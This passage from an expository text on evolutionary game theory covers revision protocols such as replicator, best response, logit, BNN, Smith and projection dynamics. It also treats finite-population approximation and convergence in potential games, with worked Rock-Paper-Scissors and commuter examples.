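In a very large population, an observer therefore can't tell which rule people use from the shares alone, but could by tracking individuals, because nobody abandons Paper under pairwise comparison and many people do under the other two rules. In a finite population, these extra switches also make random fluctuations in the share of Paper over a short time more than twice as large under either of those two rules as under pairwise comparison.

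The three rules give the same equation only because their switch rates are linear in payoffs. If people copy success at a rate c(Fⱼ) that increases with the payoff Fⱼ, strategy i grows at the rate c(Fᵢ) minus the population average of c. If dissatisfied people review at a rate r(Fᵢ) that decreases with Fᵢ, strategy i grows at the population average of r minus r(Fᵢ). Both are payoff monotonic dynamics, described in the previous section, with f equal to c or −r. The two exponential examples in that section correspond to copying success at the rate e^F and reviewing at the rate e^(−F).

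However, Weibull shows that some nonlinear rules resemble the replicator dynamic near an interior rest point. In his example, people compare payoffs with random error and copy whoever appears to earn more. Payoff differences are small near the rest point, so the chance of copying is approximately linear in them.

With several populations, even linear rules can lead to different outcomes. Suppose that payoffs are positive and that a reviewing agent keeps meeting people until it copies one, with the probability of copying each person proportional to that person's payoff. The agent then ends up with strategy j with probability xⱼFⱼ/F̄. This gives Maynard Smith's adjusted replicator dynamic, whose solutions spiral inward in Matching Pennies.

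### How closely a finite population follows the equation

Suppose that 1,000 agents use pairwise proportional imitation at the state in the table and that R = 1. In a tenth of a unit of time, about 100 clocks ring and about ten people switch, nine of them to Paper. The number switching to Paper has a standard deviation of about 3, so Paper's share rises by 0.009, give or take 0.003. With 100,000 agents, the expected rise is the same but the standard deviation falls to 0.0003.

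Thomas Kurtz proved a general theorem of this kind in 1970. Let Xₜ be the random state of a population of N agents at time t and let xₜ be the solution of the mean dynamic. Suppose that the mean dynamic is Lipschitz continuous and that the initial states X₀ converge to x₀ as N grows. Then, for every finite time T and every error ε > 0, the probability that

|Xₜ − xₜ| < ε at all times t from 0 to T

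tends to one as N tends to infinity. The whole path therefore stays close to the solution, not just its endpoint. The proof idea is the law of large numbers. A large population makes many revisions in a short time, but each moves the state by so little that all of them take place under nearly the same switch rates.

Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, give a rate for the convergence. In their model, one randomly chosen individual reviews their strategy every 1/N units of time. They prove that the probability of the population deviating by more than ε from the differential equation's solution before time T falls exponentially as N grows. The bound depends on T and ε, so a population large enough for an accurate forecast over one period may be too small for a longer one. The result also requires that the individual revision rule not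 change with N, so it doesn't cover, for example, people who optimize in small groups but imitate in large ones.

These models describe a person only by their current strategy. Grassi's (2026) University of Pisa thesis, *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games*, extends the approximation to people who also have individual states, such as a balance of tokens they can spend on a shared resource. Each person has one clock for taking actions, which may change their state, and another for revising the policy that selects those actions. People care about future rewards but are still myopic about others, because they evaluate each policy as if the population's current behavior would continue.

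Grassi's mean dynamic tracks the joint distribution of states and policies by adding the flow between states to the flow between policies. As in games without individual states, Kurtz's theorem shows that a large population follows the mean dynamic over any finite time, provided the revision protocol is smooth. In Grassi's simulations, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the population size.

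### What remains true in the long run

The time T in Kurtz's theorem has to be fixed before N grows. For a given population, the approximation eventually fails. If all switch rates are always positive, the finite population can get from any state to any other, so it visits every state infinitely often. In a coordination game, the mean dynamic may converge to one equilibrium, but the finite population will eventually leave it.

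Imitation fails in a different way, because a strategy that dies out by chance never returns. In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, solutions of the mean dynamic circle the center forever, but a finite population whose members imitate out of dissatisfaction eventually loses two of the three strategies with probability one. The closed orbits do not attract nearby paths, so nothing corrects random drift between orbits.

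A population stays near an attractor for much longer. Benaïm and Weibull show that if the solution of the mean dynamic enters an attractor's basin, the finite population reaches any given neighborhood of that attractor within a fixed time, with a probability that approaches one exponentially in N. The population then stays there for a random time that exceeds an exponential function of N.

They also show that it spends almost all of this time near the attractor's *Birkhoff center*, which consists of the states whose paths keep returning arbitrarily close to them, and the limits of such states. It includes rest points and closed orbits. In bad Rock-Paper-Scissors under the replicator dynamic, the whole boundary of the triangle attracts nearby paths, but its Birkhoff center contains only the three corners, because a path along an edge never returns to where it started.

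If all switch rates are positive, the process has a unique *stationary distribution*, which gives the fraction of time it spends in each state in the long run. As N grows, this distribution concentrates on the Birkhoff center of the mean dynamic. That set can include unstable rest points, and Michel Benaïm found conditions under which these points get no weight in the limit. If there are several attractors, which one gets the most weight depends on the probabilities of rare runs of switches against the flow, so the mean dynamic alone doesn't determine it.

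### Small noise and large populations

*Stochastic stability theory* studies which states keep positive weight in the stationary distribution as some quantity approaches a limit. Its founders, including Dean Foster and Peyton Young in 1990, kept the population size fixed and let the noise in people's choices go to zero. Sandholm illustrates this with the Stag Hunt. A player who hunts hare always earns h. A player who hunts stag earns s > h if the partner does too, and 0 otherwise. Suppose people revise their strategies in discrete periods, usually choosing the best reply but picking a strategy at random with probability ε.

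Let h = 2 and s = 3. Hunting stag is the best reply only if more than two thirds of the population hunt stag. Leaving the all-hare equilibrium takes about 2N/3 simultaneous mistakes, with probability of order ε^(2N/3), while leaving the all-stag equilibrium takes only about N/3. As ε goes to zero, the long-run distribution therefore concentrates on all-hare, although both players would earn more by hunting stag. With s = 5, the threshold is two fifths, and the distribution concentrates on all-stag.

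The prediction may take an extremely long time to become relevant. With s = 3 and ε = 0.01, the factor ε^(N/3) for the easier transition is 10⁻²⁰ when N = 30 and 10⁻²⁰⁰ when N = 300. Sandholm therefore advises using the history-dependent predictions of deterministic models unless the time horizon is very long. But the wait can be short if people interact only with neighbors. On a circle, a single hare hunter can start a chain reaction that converts the whole population.

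Measuring how hard it is to leave an equilibrium by counting mistakes also relies on many people revising at once. If each person revises on a separate random clock, the population has to leave one person at a time. If people are also less likely to make mistakes that lose them more payoff, the difficulty of leaving depends on the payoff losses along the way as well as the number of mistakes.

Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson argued for the other limit, in which the noise stays fixed and N goes to infinity, because real choices are noisy and evolutionary models are meant for large populations. Benaïm and Weibull also keep individual behavior fixed as N grows. The noise then remains part of the mean dynamic, as the mutation term does in the replicator equation with mutation.

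The two limits can give opposite predictions. Suppose people playing bad Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = 1 and l = 2 imitate out of dissatisfaction, but also switch at random to each of the other strategies at rate μ. If μ stays at 0.1, every path of the mean dynamic converges to the even mix, so a very large population spends almost all its time near it. If N stays fixed and μ goes to zero, strategies die out by chance long before random switching restores them, and the population spends almost all its time with everyone playing the same strategy.

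## Sandholm's families of revision protocols

Observers rarely know exactly how people revise their choices, so Sandholm groups similar protocols into families. If every member of a family leads to the same kind of outcome, knowing the family is enough to predict it. He compares the families by two conditions that link a population's motion to its payoffs.

### Two conditions on the motion

Let V(x) be the list of rates dxᵢ/dt at state x.

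- *Positive correlation:* whenever V(x) is not zero, V(x)·F(x) > 0.
- *Nash stationarity:* V(x) is zero if and only if x is a Nash equilibrium.

The rates in V(x) sum to zero, so V(x)·F(x) divided by n is the covariance between the strategies' rates of change and their payoffs, with each strategy weighted equally. Geometrically, the direction of motion must make an acute angle with the payoff vector. This condition restricts the motion much less than payoff monotonicity does, because it imposes only one inequality at each state.

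Positive correlation implies half of Nash stationarity, namely that every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. Let x be a Nash equilibrium. The motion at x cannot leave the simplex, so V(x) = c(y − x) for some state y and some c ≥ 0. By the definition of equilibrium, (y − x)·F(x) ≤ 0, so V(x)·F(x) ≤ 0. Positive correlation then implies V(x) = 0.

The other half, that every rest point is a Nash equilibrium, does not follow. The rest points also do not determine whether people respond sensibly to payoffs. For example, running the replicator dynamic backward keeps all its rest points but makes V·F negative everywhere else.

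### Imitation

A person who imitates meets a random member of the population and decides whether to copy that member's strategy. The switch rate from i to j is therefore

ρᵢⱼ = xⱼrᵢⱼ,

where xⱼ is the chance of meeting a user of j and rᵢⱼ depends on payoffs. Sandholm requires that if j earns at least as much as i, then the net rate of imitation from any third strategy k to j, rₖⱼ − rⱼₖ, is at least as high as the net rate from k to i. The mean dynamic is

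dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ(rⱼᵢ − rᵢⱼ).

The three linear rules that produce the replicator dynamic all belong to this family. So does the *imitative logit* rule, under which people keep meeting others until they copy someone, copying a user of strategy j they meet with probability proportional to e^(Fⱼ/η). The noise level η measures how loosely choices follow payoffs. When η is small, the population moves almost as if everyone chose the best strategy, except near the boundary of the simplex.

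All these dynamics satisfy positive correlation, because every growing strategy earns more than every shrinking one. They fail Nash stationarity because nobody can copy an absent strategy, so a population can rest while a better strategy goes unused. Such rest points are unstable, but a population near one moves slowly and may take a long time to leave.

### Best response and logit choice

Itzhak Gilboa and Akihiko Matsui introduced the *best response dynamic* in 1991. People revise at rate one and switch to a strategy with the highest current payoff. If b is a mix of such strategies,

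dx/dt = b − x.

When only one strategy is best, the population moves straight toward the state where everyone uses it. The product V·F equals the highest payoff minus the average payoff, which is positive except at a Nash equilibrium, so the dynamic satisfies both conditions.

Under the best response protocol, people must know every payoff exactly, and their choices jump when the best strategy changes. There may also be several paths from the same state. In the coordination game with payoffs x₁ and 2x₂, a population at (2/3, 1/3) can stay there or leave for either corner, at once or later.

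*Logit choice* smooths out the jumps. A revising agent picks strategy i with probability proportional to e^(Fᵢ/η), which gives

dxᵢ/dt = e^(Fᵢ/η) / Σₖ e^(Fₖ/η) − xᵢ.

A large η makes choices nearly random, and a small η makes them nearly optimal. Logit is the best-known *perturbed best response* protocol. In this family, people choose the strategy with the highest payoff after random disturbances are added to the payoffs.

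With the disturbances, both conditions hold only approximately. In the coordination game with η = 0.5, the state where everyone uses strategy 2 is a strict Nash equilibrium. About 1.8 percent of revising agents there still choose strategy 1, so the population moves away from the equilibrium, and V·F is about −0.036. At the nearest rest point, about 2 percent of the population uses strategy 1.

Josef Hofbauer and Sandholm restored positive correlation by replacing payoffs with *virtual payoffs*. Under logit choice, these are Fᵢ − η log xᵢ, up to a constant, so rarer strategies get a larger bonus. At a rest point all virtual payoffs are equal, so each xᵢ is proportional to e^(Fᵢ/η). Experimental economists call these rest points quantal response equilibria.

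### Excess payoffs and pairwise comparison

In *Excess Payoff Dynamics and Other Well-Behaved Evolutionary Dynamics*, Sandholm (2005) looked for smooth dynamics that satisfy both conditions exactly. His solution assumes that agents make a moderate effort, so they tend to find strategies that do better than average, but not necessarily the best one. An agent switches to strategy j at a rate τⱼ that depends on the excess payoffs F̂ but not on the agent's current strategy. The rates must vary continuously, and τ·F̂ must be positive whenever some strategy earns more than average.

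The simplest example is the *Brown-von Neumann-Nash (BNN) dynamic*, in which τⱼ = [F̂ⱼ]₊:

dxᵢ/dt = [F̂ᵢ]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ [F̂ⱼ]₊.

George Brown and John von Neumann introduced the Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamic in 1950 for symmetric zero-sum games. A year later John Nash used a discrete-time version to prove that equilibria exist. Game theorists then forgot the dynamic for about 40 years.

We can check positive correlation by computing V·F. The components of V sum to zero, so V·F = V·F̂. The outflow term contributes nothing because x·F̂ = 0, which leaves V·F = τ·F̂. For the BNN dynamic, this is the sum of the squared positive excess payoffs. At a Nash equilibrium no excess payoff is positive, so switching stops. At any other state V·F is positive, so the population moves.

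Revision has to slow down as the possible gains shrink. If people instead revised at a fixed rate and chose strategies in proportion to positive excess payoffs, a tiny payoff change could move the probability of choosing a strategy from one to zero. Excess payoff protocols avoid such jumps, but they require people to know the average payoff in the population, which they would be unlikely to learn unless a central planner announced it.

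*Pairwise comparison* requires less information. An agent picks a strategy from the list of all strategies, without regard to its popularity, and may switch only if it earns more than the agent's current strategy. The simplest case is the *Smith dynamic*, with ρᵢⱼ = [Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼ[Fᵢ − Fⱼ]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ [Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊.

M. J. Smith proposed the pairwise comparison protocol in 1984 to describe how drivers adjust their routes in a highway network. It differs from pairwise proportional imitation only in how people find a candidate strategy.

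Each switch from i to j raises the payoff of the person who switches by Fⱼ − Fᵢ. Summing these gains over all switches gives

V·F = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ[Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊².

This sum is zero only if nobody could gain by switching, in which case nobody switches. At any other state it is positive, so the population is moving. Both conditions therefore hold. Under pairwise proportional imitation, each term also contains the factor xⱼ. A better strategy that nobody uses therefore adds nothing to the sum, which is why Nash stationarity fails for imitation.

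| Family | Example and its switch rate from i to j | Payoffs an agent must know | Positive correlation | Nash stationarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Replicator: xⱼ[Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊ | One or two | Yes | No |
| Best response | Best response: 1 if j alone is best, otherwise 0 | All, exactly | Yes | Yes |
| Perturbed best response | Logit: e^(Fⱼ/η) / Σₖ e^(Fₖ/η) | All | Approximately | Approximately |
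| Excess payoff | BNN: [Fⱼ − F̄]₊ | The candidate's and the average | Yes | Yes |
| Pairwise comparison | Smith: [Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊ | Two | Yes | Yes |

All five families assume that people respond only to the current situation. *Optimal Strategy Revision in Population Games* (2025) proves that a forward-looking protocol, in which people maximize payoffs over a finite time horizon, can also satisfy both conditions.

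### One state under all five dynamics

In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = l = 1, suppose that half the population plays Rock, 30 percent Paper and 20 percent Scissors. The payoffs are −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2, and the average payoff is zero.

Under the replicator dynamic, each share changes at the rate xᵢFᵢ, which gives (−0.05, 0.09, −0.04). Under the BNN dynamic, only Paper has a positive excess payoff, so every strategy loses 0.3 times its share and Paper gains 0.3. Under the Smith dynamic, the flows are 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 from Rock to Paper, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 from Scissors to Paper, and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 from Scissors to Rock. Under best response, everyone who revises chooses Paper. The logit figures use η = 0.1.

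| Dynamic | Rock | Paper | Scissors | V·F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | −0.05 | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.005 + 0.027 + 0.008 = 0.040 |
| BNN | −0.15 | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.015 + 0.063 + 0.012 = 0.090 |
| Smith | −0.18 | 0.30 | −0.12 | 0.018 + 0.090 + 0.024 = 0.132 |
| Best response | −0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.050 + 0.210 + 0.040 = 0.300 |
| Logit | −0.482 | 0.676 | −0.193 | about 0.290 |

V·F is positive in every row. Paper is the only strategy that earns more than average here, so the BNN and best response dynamics move in the same direction, with BNN moving at 0.3 times the speed of best response. The Smith dynamic moves in a different direction because some Scissors players switch to Rock, which earns less than average but more than Scissors.

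### Closed orbits or convergence

From this state, the replicator dynamic follows a closed orbit, while the other four dynamics converge to the center. Sandholm traces the difference to *inflow-outflow symmetry*. Under all five dynamics, the flow from i to j is proportional to xᵢ, because only users of i can leave it. Under imitation, the flow is also proportional to xⱼ, while under the other four dynamics it does not depend directly on xⱼ.

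This matters because it affects the divergence of the vector field, which measures how fast small areas grow. Under the Smith dynamic, the flow from i to j is xᵢ[Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊. As people switch, xᵢ falls and the flow weakens, which contributes −[Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊ to the divergence. When w = l, switches between i and j don't change the payoff difference, so it contributes nothing, and the divergence is minus the sum of all positive payoff differences. At the state in the table, this is −(0.4 + 0.5 + 0.1) = −1.

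Under pairwise proportional imitation, the flow from strategy i to strategy j is xᵢxⱼ[Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊. Switching lowers xᵢ but raises xⱼ, so the contribution is (xᵢ − xⱼ)[Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊. The contributions are 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 from Rock to Paper, −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05 from Scissors to Paper, and −0.3 × 0.1 = −0.03 from Scissors to Rock. They sum to zero, as they do at every state in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, so the replicator dynamic preserves area in that game.

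The same calculation gives a divergence of −2 for the best response and logit dynamics, and −3 times the sum of the positive excess payoffs for the BNN dynamic. All four non-imitative dynamics therefore shrink areas everywhere except possibly at the center. They cannot have a closed orbit, because the area inside one would have to stay constant. Since the dynamics are planar and the center is their only rest point, every path converges to the center.

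On the best response path, the population first heads for all-Paper. After about 0.41 units of time it reaches (0.33, 0.53, 0.13), where Paper and Scissors both earn 0.2, and it turns toward all-Scissors. While a strategy is the target, its payoff shrinks in proportion to e^(−t), because it would earn zero if everyone used it. The old and new targets earn the same payoff at each turn, so the highest payoff falls exponentially along the whole path, and the population approaches the center through infinitely many turns.

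### Adding direct search to imitation

Imitation fails Nash stationarity only because people never try absent strategies. Suppose instead that people usually imitate but sometimes search directly. If I is an imitative dynamic and W is an excess payoff or pairwise comparison dynamic, the combined motion is

V = (1 − ε)I + εW,

where ε is the weight on direct search. Sandholm proves that with an excess payoff dynamic as W, this hybrid satisfies both conditions for any positive ε, however small, and he later extended the result to pairwise comparison.

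At a Nash equilibrium, I and W are both zero, so the hybrid is at rest. At any other state, W·F is positive and I·F is at least zero, so V·F is positive. The two components therefore cannot cancel each other, and the population moves.

In an all-Rock population in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, imitation produces no change. With Smith-type search and ε = 0.01, Paper appears at a rate of 0.01. It then spreads mainly by imitation and reaches 10 percent of the population after about 2.5 units of time.

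Random mutation would also introduce Paper, but along with Scissors, which earns less than Rock. Near a strict equilibrium, mutation moves people toward worse strategies, so positive correlation fails and the rest points only approximate Nash equilibria. Direct search avoids both problems because people switch only when switching raises their payoff.

Even a little search changes the long-run outcome in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors. The replicator part contributes nothing to the divergence and the Smith part contributes a negative amount, so every path converges to the center for any ε > 0. In games where an equilibrium's stability is not sensitive to such small changes, people can search without affecting the equilibrium's stability. For example, if they search at rates equal to the squares of the positive excess payoffs, the rates near an equilibrium are too small to affect the linear approximation,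 so the hybrid's eigenvalues there are 1 − ε times those of the imitative dynamic. An equilibrium whose eigenvalues all have nonzero real parts is then stable under the hybrid if and only if it is stable under imitation.

Innovation can also be one of the strategies in the game instead of part of the revision protocol. In *Diversity in Schumpeterian Games* (Falniowski and Pliś, 2025), firms choose between innovating and keeping a proven technology, and the unique evolutionarily stable state contains both kinds of firm. Pairwise imitation and pairwise comparison lead to the same mix if both strategies are present at the start. If no firm innovates at first, imitation never produces an innovator, but pairwise comparison does.

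### How the families match Weibull's classes

Sandholm's imitative dynamics are the same as Weibull's payoff monotonic ones, as Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) note in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*. Sandholm's condition on net imitation rates puts the growth rates in the same order as payoffs. Conversely, any payoff monotonic growth rates gᵢ arise when people copy a user of j at the rate K + gⱼ, with K large enough to keep all the rates positive. The inflow to strategy i is then xᵢ(K + gᵢ) and the outflow is Kxᵢ, so the net flow is xᵢgᵢ. The net imitation rate from k to j is gⱼ − gₖ, which satisfies Sandholm's condition.

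| Weibull's class | Corresponding protocols |
|---|---|
| Aggregate monotonic | The linear imitation rules, up to a change of speed |
| Convex monotonic | Includes copying success at a rate that is an increasing, convex function of payoff |
| Payoff monotonic | All of Sandholm's imitative protocols |
| Payoff positive | Some imitative protocols, and some outside Sandholm's definition |
| Not a selection dynamic | Best response, logit, BNN, Smith and the hybrids |

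The dynamics in the last row are not selection dynamics because they let absent strategies appear. In an all-Rock population, Paper's share is zero but increases at rate 1 under the Smith dynamic, so no finite growth rate gᵢ can describe the motion. Conversely, some of Weibull's weakly payoff positive dynamics violate positive correlation, so neither author's framework contains the other.

Weibull and Sandholm also rule out non-equilibrium outcomes differently. The dynamics Weibull studies can rest at states where people ignore a better strategy, so he excludes those states by requiring stability or convergence from the interior. Sandholm doesn't need these requirements when a dynamic satisfies Nash stationarity, because every rest point is then a Nash equilibrium.

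Mertikopoulos and Viossat argue that Sandholm's definition of imitation is too narrow because it requires the chance of considering a strategy to equal that strategy's share of the population. Suppose an agent observes three people, lists the different strategies they use and picks one from the list at random. If two strategies are in use and one has a 10 percent share, the agent considers the rare one with probability 13.6 percent. Strategies that nobody uses stay unused, so this is still a selection dynamic, but the rare strategy can grow faster than a common one that earns slightly more.

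If people then copy based only on the other strategy's success, or only on dissatisfaction with their own, they keep switching even when all payoffs are equal. The bias toward rare strategies therefore changes the strategies' shares of the population, and positive correlation fails. Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that if people switch only to strategies that earn more, a suitable version of positive correlation can hold even though payoff monotonicity fails.

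### Projection and Riemannian dynamics

The *projection dynamic* follows payoffs as directly as the simplex allows. In the interior, each share changes at a rate equal to its strategy's payoff minus the unweighted mean of all the payoffs:

dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ − (1/n) Σⱼ Fⱼ.

At the state (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the motion is (−0.1, 0.3, −0.2) and V·F is 0.14. The protocol [Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊/xᵢ produces this equation, up to a change of speed. Ratul Lahkar and Sandholm call it "revision driven by insecurity" because users of a rare strategy are especially likely to reconsider. Dividing by xᵢ cancels the effect of strategy i's share on its outflow, so the flow between two strategies does not depend directly on either share. Inflow and outflow are therefore symmetric again, and the paths in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors are circles around the center.

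A circle that is too large would cross the edge of the triangle, so a path that reaches an edge slides along it to the midpoint and then follows the largest circle that fits inside. Paths can therefore merge, which never happens under the replicator dynamic. The projection dynamic satisfies both conditions, but it is discontinuous at the boundary, and Sandholm doubts that it suits applications.

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2018), in *Riemannian game dynamics*, show that the projection and replicator dynamics solve the same kind of problem. At each state, the population moves in the direction z that maximizes the gain z·F minus a cost of motion. The entries of z must sum to zero. One class of costs is

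(1/2) Σᵢ zᵢ²/xᵢᵖ,

where p determines how costly it is to change the share of a rare strategy. With p = 0, the cost is the same everywhere and the solution is the projection dynamic. With p = 1, the best direction satisfies Fᵢ − zᵢ/xᵢ = μ for some constant μ. Because the zᵢ sum to zero, μ must be the average payoff, and zᵢ = xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄) is the replicator dynamic.

Positive correlation follows from the maximization. Standing still has zero gain and zero cost, so if the population moves, its gain V·F must be at least as large as the cost, which is positive. As p increases, the closed orbits in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors change from circles to nearly triangular loops. The cost also determines which boundary states are rest points. When p = 0, these are all Nash equilibria, but under the smooth versions, including the replicator dynamic, they also include states where an unused strategy has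 a higher payoff than those in use.

Other cost functions treat some strategies as similar, so people switch between them more easily. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm obtain a *nested* replicator dynamic in which people compare their strategy with similar ones more often than with the rest. In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors with two similar strategies, this stretches the closed orbits along the edge that joins those two.

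*Payoff-Aware Prediction of Population Game Dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of motion from data. An online platform, for example, might want to know how creators would move between content categories under a new reward scheme. The method learns the cost from behavior under earlier schemes and combines it with the new payoffs. It performs well on simulated games and on data from YouTube's trending lists in several countries. Whatever cost the method learns, the interior rest points are the Nash equilibria of the new game. The prediction assumes that costs stay the same when payoffs change and that past payoffs varied in the directions in which the new ones differ.

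### Choosing from small samples

The protocols so far use exact payoffs at the current population state. Under a *sampling best response* protocol, a revising agent observes the strategies of k randomly chosen agents and plays the best response to the mix in that sample. The agent must know the payoff function to find this best response.

Sampling can select one strict equilibrium from almost every starting state. In the coordination game with payoffs x₁ and 2x₂, let k = 2. If the sample contains one user of each strategy, strategy 1 would earn 0.5 and strategy 2 would earn 1. People therefore choose strategy 1 only if both people in the sample use it, and

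dx₁/dt = x₁² − x₁.

This is negative whenever both strategies are in use, so strategy 2 takes over the population if its initial share is positive. Starting from 1 percent, it reaches half the population after about 4.6 units of time. Under the replicator, BNN and Smith dynamics, strategy 1 would take over from the same starting state.

When 90 percent of the population use strategy 1, it earns 0.9 and strategy 2 earns 0.2, but people move toward strategy 2. V·F is then −0.063, so positive correlation fails. Nash stationarity fails too, because the mixed equilibrium (2/3, 1/3) is no longer a rest point. Both strict equilibria are still rest points, but only one is stable.

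Sandholm's *Minicourse on Evolutionary Game Theory* (2018) gives the general result for two strategies. Suppose strategy i is the unique best response whenever at least a share 1/k of the population uses it. People then choose the other strategy j only if everyone in their sample of k uses it, which happens with probability xⱼᵏ. So dxⱼ/dt is at most xⱼᵏ − xⱼ, and i takes over from any positive starting share.

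The same argument can be applied to larger games by eliminating strategies one at a time. Sandholm's example is a game from Peyton Young with payoff rows (6, 0, 0), (5, 7, 5) and (0, 5, 8), in which all three corners are strict equilibria. With samples of two, people choose strategy 1 only if both members of the sample use it, so it dies out. Strategy 3 then replaces strategy 2, because it is the best response to a sample with one user of each. Every path that starts with all three strategies present converges to the state where everyone uses strategy 3.

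## Convergence in potential and supermodular games

The revision protocol determines whether a population in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors cycles or converges. In some other games the protocol matters much less, because the payoffs rule out cycling. The most general results of this kind concern potential games, in which a single function of the population state contains all the information about incentives.

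### Potential games

A population game is a *potential game* if some function f, the potential, has the payoffs as its partial derivatives, so that ∂f/∂xᵢ = Fᵢ(x) for every strategy i. If payoffs are smooth, such a function exists exactly when

∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ

for every pair of strategies. New users of j must affect the payoff to i exactly as much as new users of i affect the payoff to j.

These derivatives describe the effect of adding people to the population, but shares must sum to one, so Sandholm also gives a weaker condition that involves only payoff differences and switches between strategies. This condition is enough for the convergence results below, and every single-population game with two strategies meets it. Rock-Paper-Scissors fails both conditions for all positive w and l. For instance, extra Paper changes Rock's payoff at the rate −l, while extra Rock changes Paper's at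 the rate w.

Random matching produces a potential game if the two players in a match always receive the same payoff. Population geneticists use such games to model genes that share an organism. Congestion games are also potential games, because an extra driver on one route delays drivers on another only where the routes overlap, and the effect is the same in both directions. Beckmann and his coauthors used a potential to analyze traffic in 1956, four decades before Monderer and Shapley defined potential games for finitely many players.

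### Why potential rises

With V(x) again standing for the list of rates dxᵢ/dt, the chain rule gives

df/dt = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dt) = F(x)·V(x).

Positive correlation makes the right-hand side positive whenever the population moves, so the same function f is a Lyapunov function for every dynamic that satisfies positive correlation. These dynamics have no closed orbits, because f increases as the population moves and cannot return to its starting value.

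*Technical supplement to "Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics"* (Sandholm, 2013) completes the argument by showing why rising potential leads to convergence. Since f is bounded, it rises toward some value f* along any path and never exceeds it. Let z be a limit point, a state that the path keeps coming arbitrarily close to, so that f(z) = f*. If z were not a rest point, a path starting at z would have potential above f* one unit of time later. The original path would at some point pass so close to z that its potential would also exceed f* one unit of time later. This is impossible, so z must be a rest point.

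If the dynamic also satisfies Nash stationarity, as the BNN and Smith dynamics do, all limit points are Nash equilibria. Under imitation, the limit points may also include states where a better strategy goes unused. The argument assumes a smooth dynamic, but a similar argument works for the best response dynamic, under which f rises at a rate equal to the highest excess payoff. Under the logit dynamic, positive correlation holds for virtual payoffs, so f − η Σ xᵢ log xᵢ increases instead of f, and the population converges to logit equilibria.

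*On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games* (2017) proves that in almost every potential game, and from almost every starting point, there is only one best-response path, and it converges exponentially fast to an equilibrium in pure strategies. The theorem applies to games between separate players, each with their own mixed strategy. But within a single population, play can converge to a mixed equilibrium, as in Hawk-Dove.

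### Which equilibria attract

The Nash equilibria of a potential game are the states that satisfy the first-order conditions for maximizing f over the simplex, so they can include saddle points and minima as well as maxima. For dynamics with both positive correlation and Nash stationarity, Sandholm proves that a state is asymptotically stable if and only if it is a local maximum of f and an isolated equilibrium.

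His example is a coordination game with payoffs x₁, 2x₂ and 3x₃. The game has seven equilibria, and its potential, f = (x₁² + 2x₂² + 3x₃²)/2, is half the average payoff.

| Equilibrium | Payoff to strategies in use | Potential | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | Local maximum |
| (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | Local maximum |
| (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 1.5 | Local maximum |
| (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 2/3 | 0.333 | Saddle |
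| (3/4, 0, 1/4) | 3/4 | 0.375 | Saddle |
| (0, 3/5, 2/5) | 6/5 | 0.6 | Saddle |
| (6/11, 3/11, 2/11) | 6/11 | 0.273 | Minimum |

Only the three corners are stable. At each saddle, the absent strategy would earn nothing, so if a few agents adopt it, they soon switch away. But if either of the two strategies in use gains a few users, its payoff rises above the other's and the population moves along the edge to a corner. Paths leave the interior equilibrium in every direction.

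We can also use potential to find where a path ends without solving the equations. The potential at (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) is about 0.41. The states with potential of at most 0.375 form a barrier across the triangle that separates the first corner from the other two. A path cannot cross this barrier without losing potential, and the first corner is the only rest point on its side. Under every protocol with positive correlation, everyone therefore ends up using strategy 1, although they would earn three times as much if all used strategy 3. From starting states nearer the barrier, the outcome can depend on the protocol.

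At a high noise level of η = 0.5, however, the game has only three rest points under the logit dynamic, two of them stable.

Two of the dynamics climb the potential as steeply as possible. In the interior, the projection dynamic crosses the contour lines of f at right angles. The replicator dynamic does the same after a change of variables from each share xᵢ to 2√xᵢ, which turns the triangle into part of a sphere and magnifies changes in rare strategies.

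Near a strict equilibrium, a version of the ascent argument works in any game. Payoffs there are almost constant, and a game with constant payoffs always has a potential, the sum of xᵢ times the payoff to i. Sandholm uses this sum, with payoffs fixed at their equilibrium values, to prove that strict equilibria are asymptotically stable. His proof requires the angle between motion and payoffs to stay at least a fixed amount below 90 degrees. Imitation, excess payoff and pairwise comparison dynamics all meet this condition near such an equilibrium.

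### Two routes to work

Suppose commuters choose between two routes. Route 1 always takes an hour, while route 2 takes x₂ hours, where x₂ is the share of commuters using it. Route 2 is faster unless everyone takes it, so in the only equilibrium everyone takes route 2 and the trip takes an hour.

The potential is f = −x₁ − x₂²/2, where x₁ and x₂ are the shares of drivers on routes 1 and 2. Since x₁ + x₂ = 1, this equals −(1 + x₁²)/2. Under the Smith dynamic, drivers leave route 1 at the rate x₁(1 − x₂) = x₁². Starting from an even split, x₁ = 1/(2 + t), so a tenth of the drivers still use route 1 after eight units of time. Potential rises over time from −0.625 toward its maximum of −0.5.

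The average trip takes x₁ + x₂² hours. It is shortest at the even split, where it takes 45 minutes, and lengthens to an hour as drivers switch to route 2. Each driver who switches saves time but slows down everyone already on that route. The potential leaves out this delay to others, because it adds up the travel times drivers would have if they entered each road one at a time and were not slowed by those who came later.

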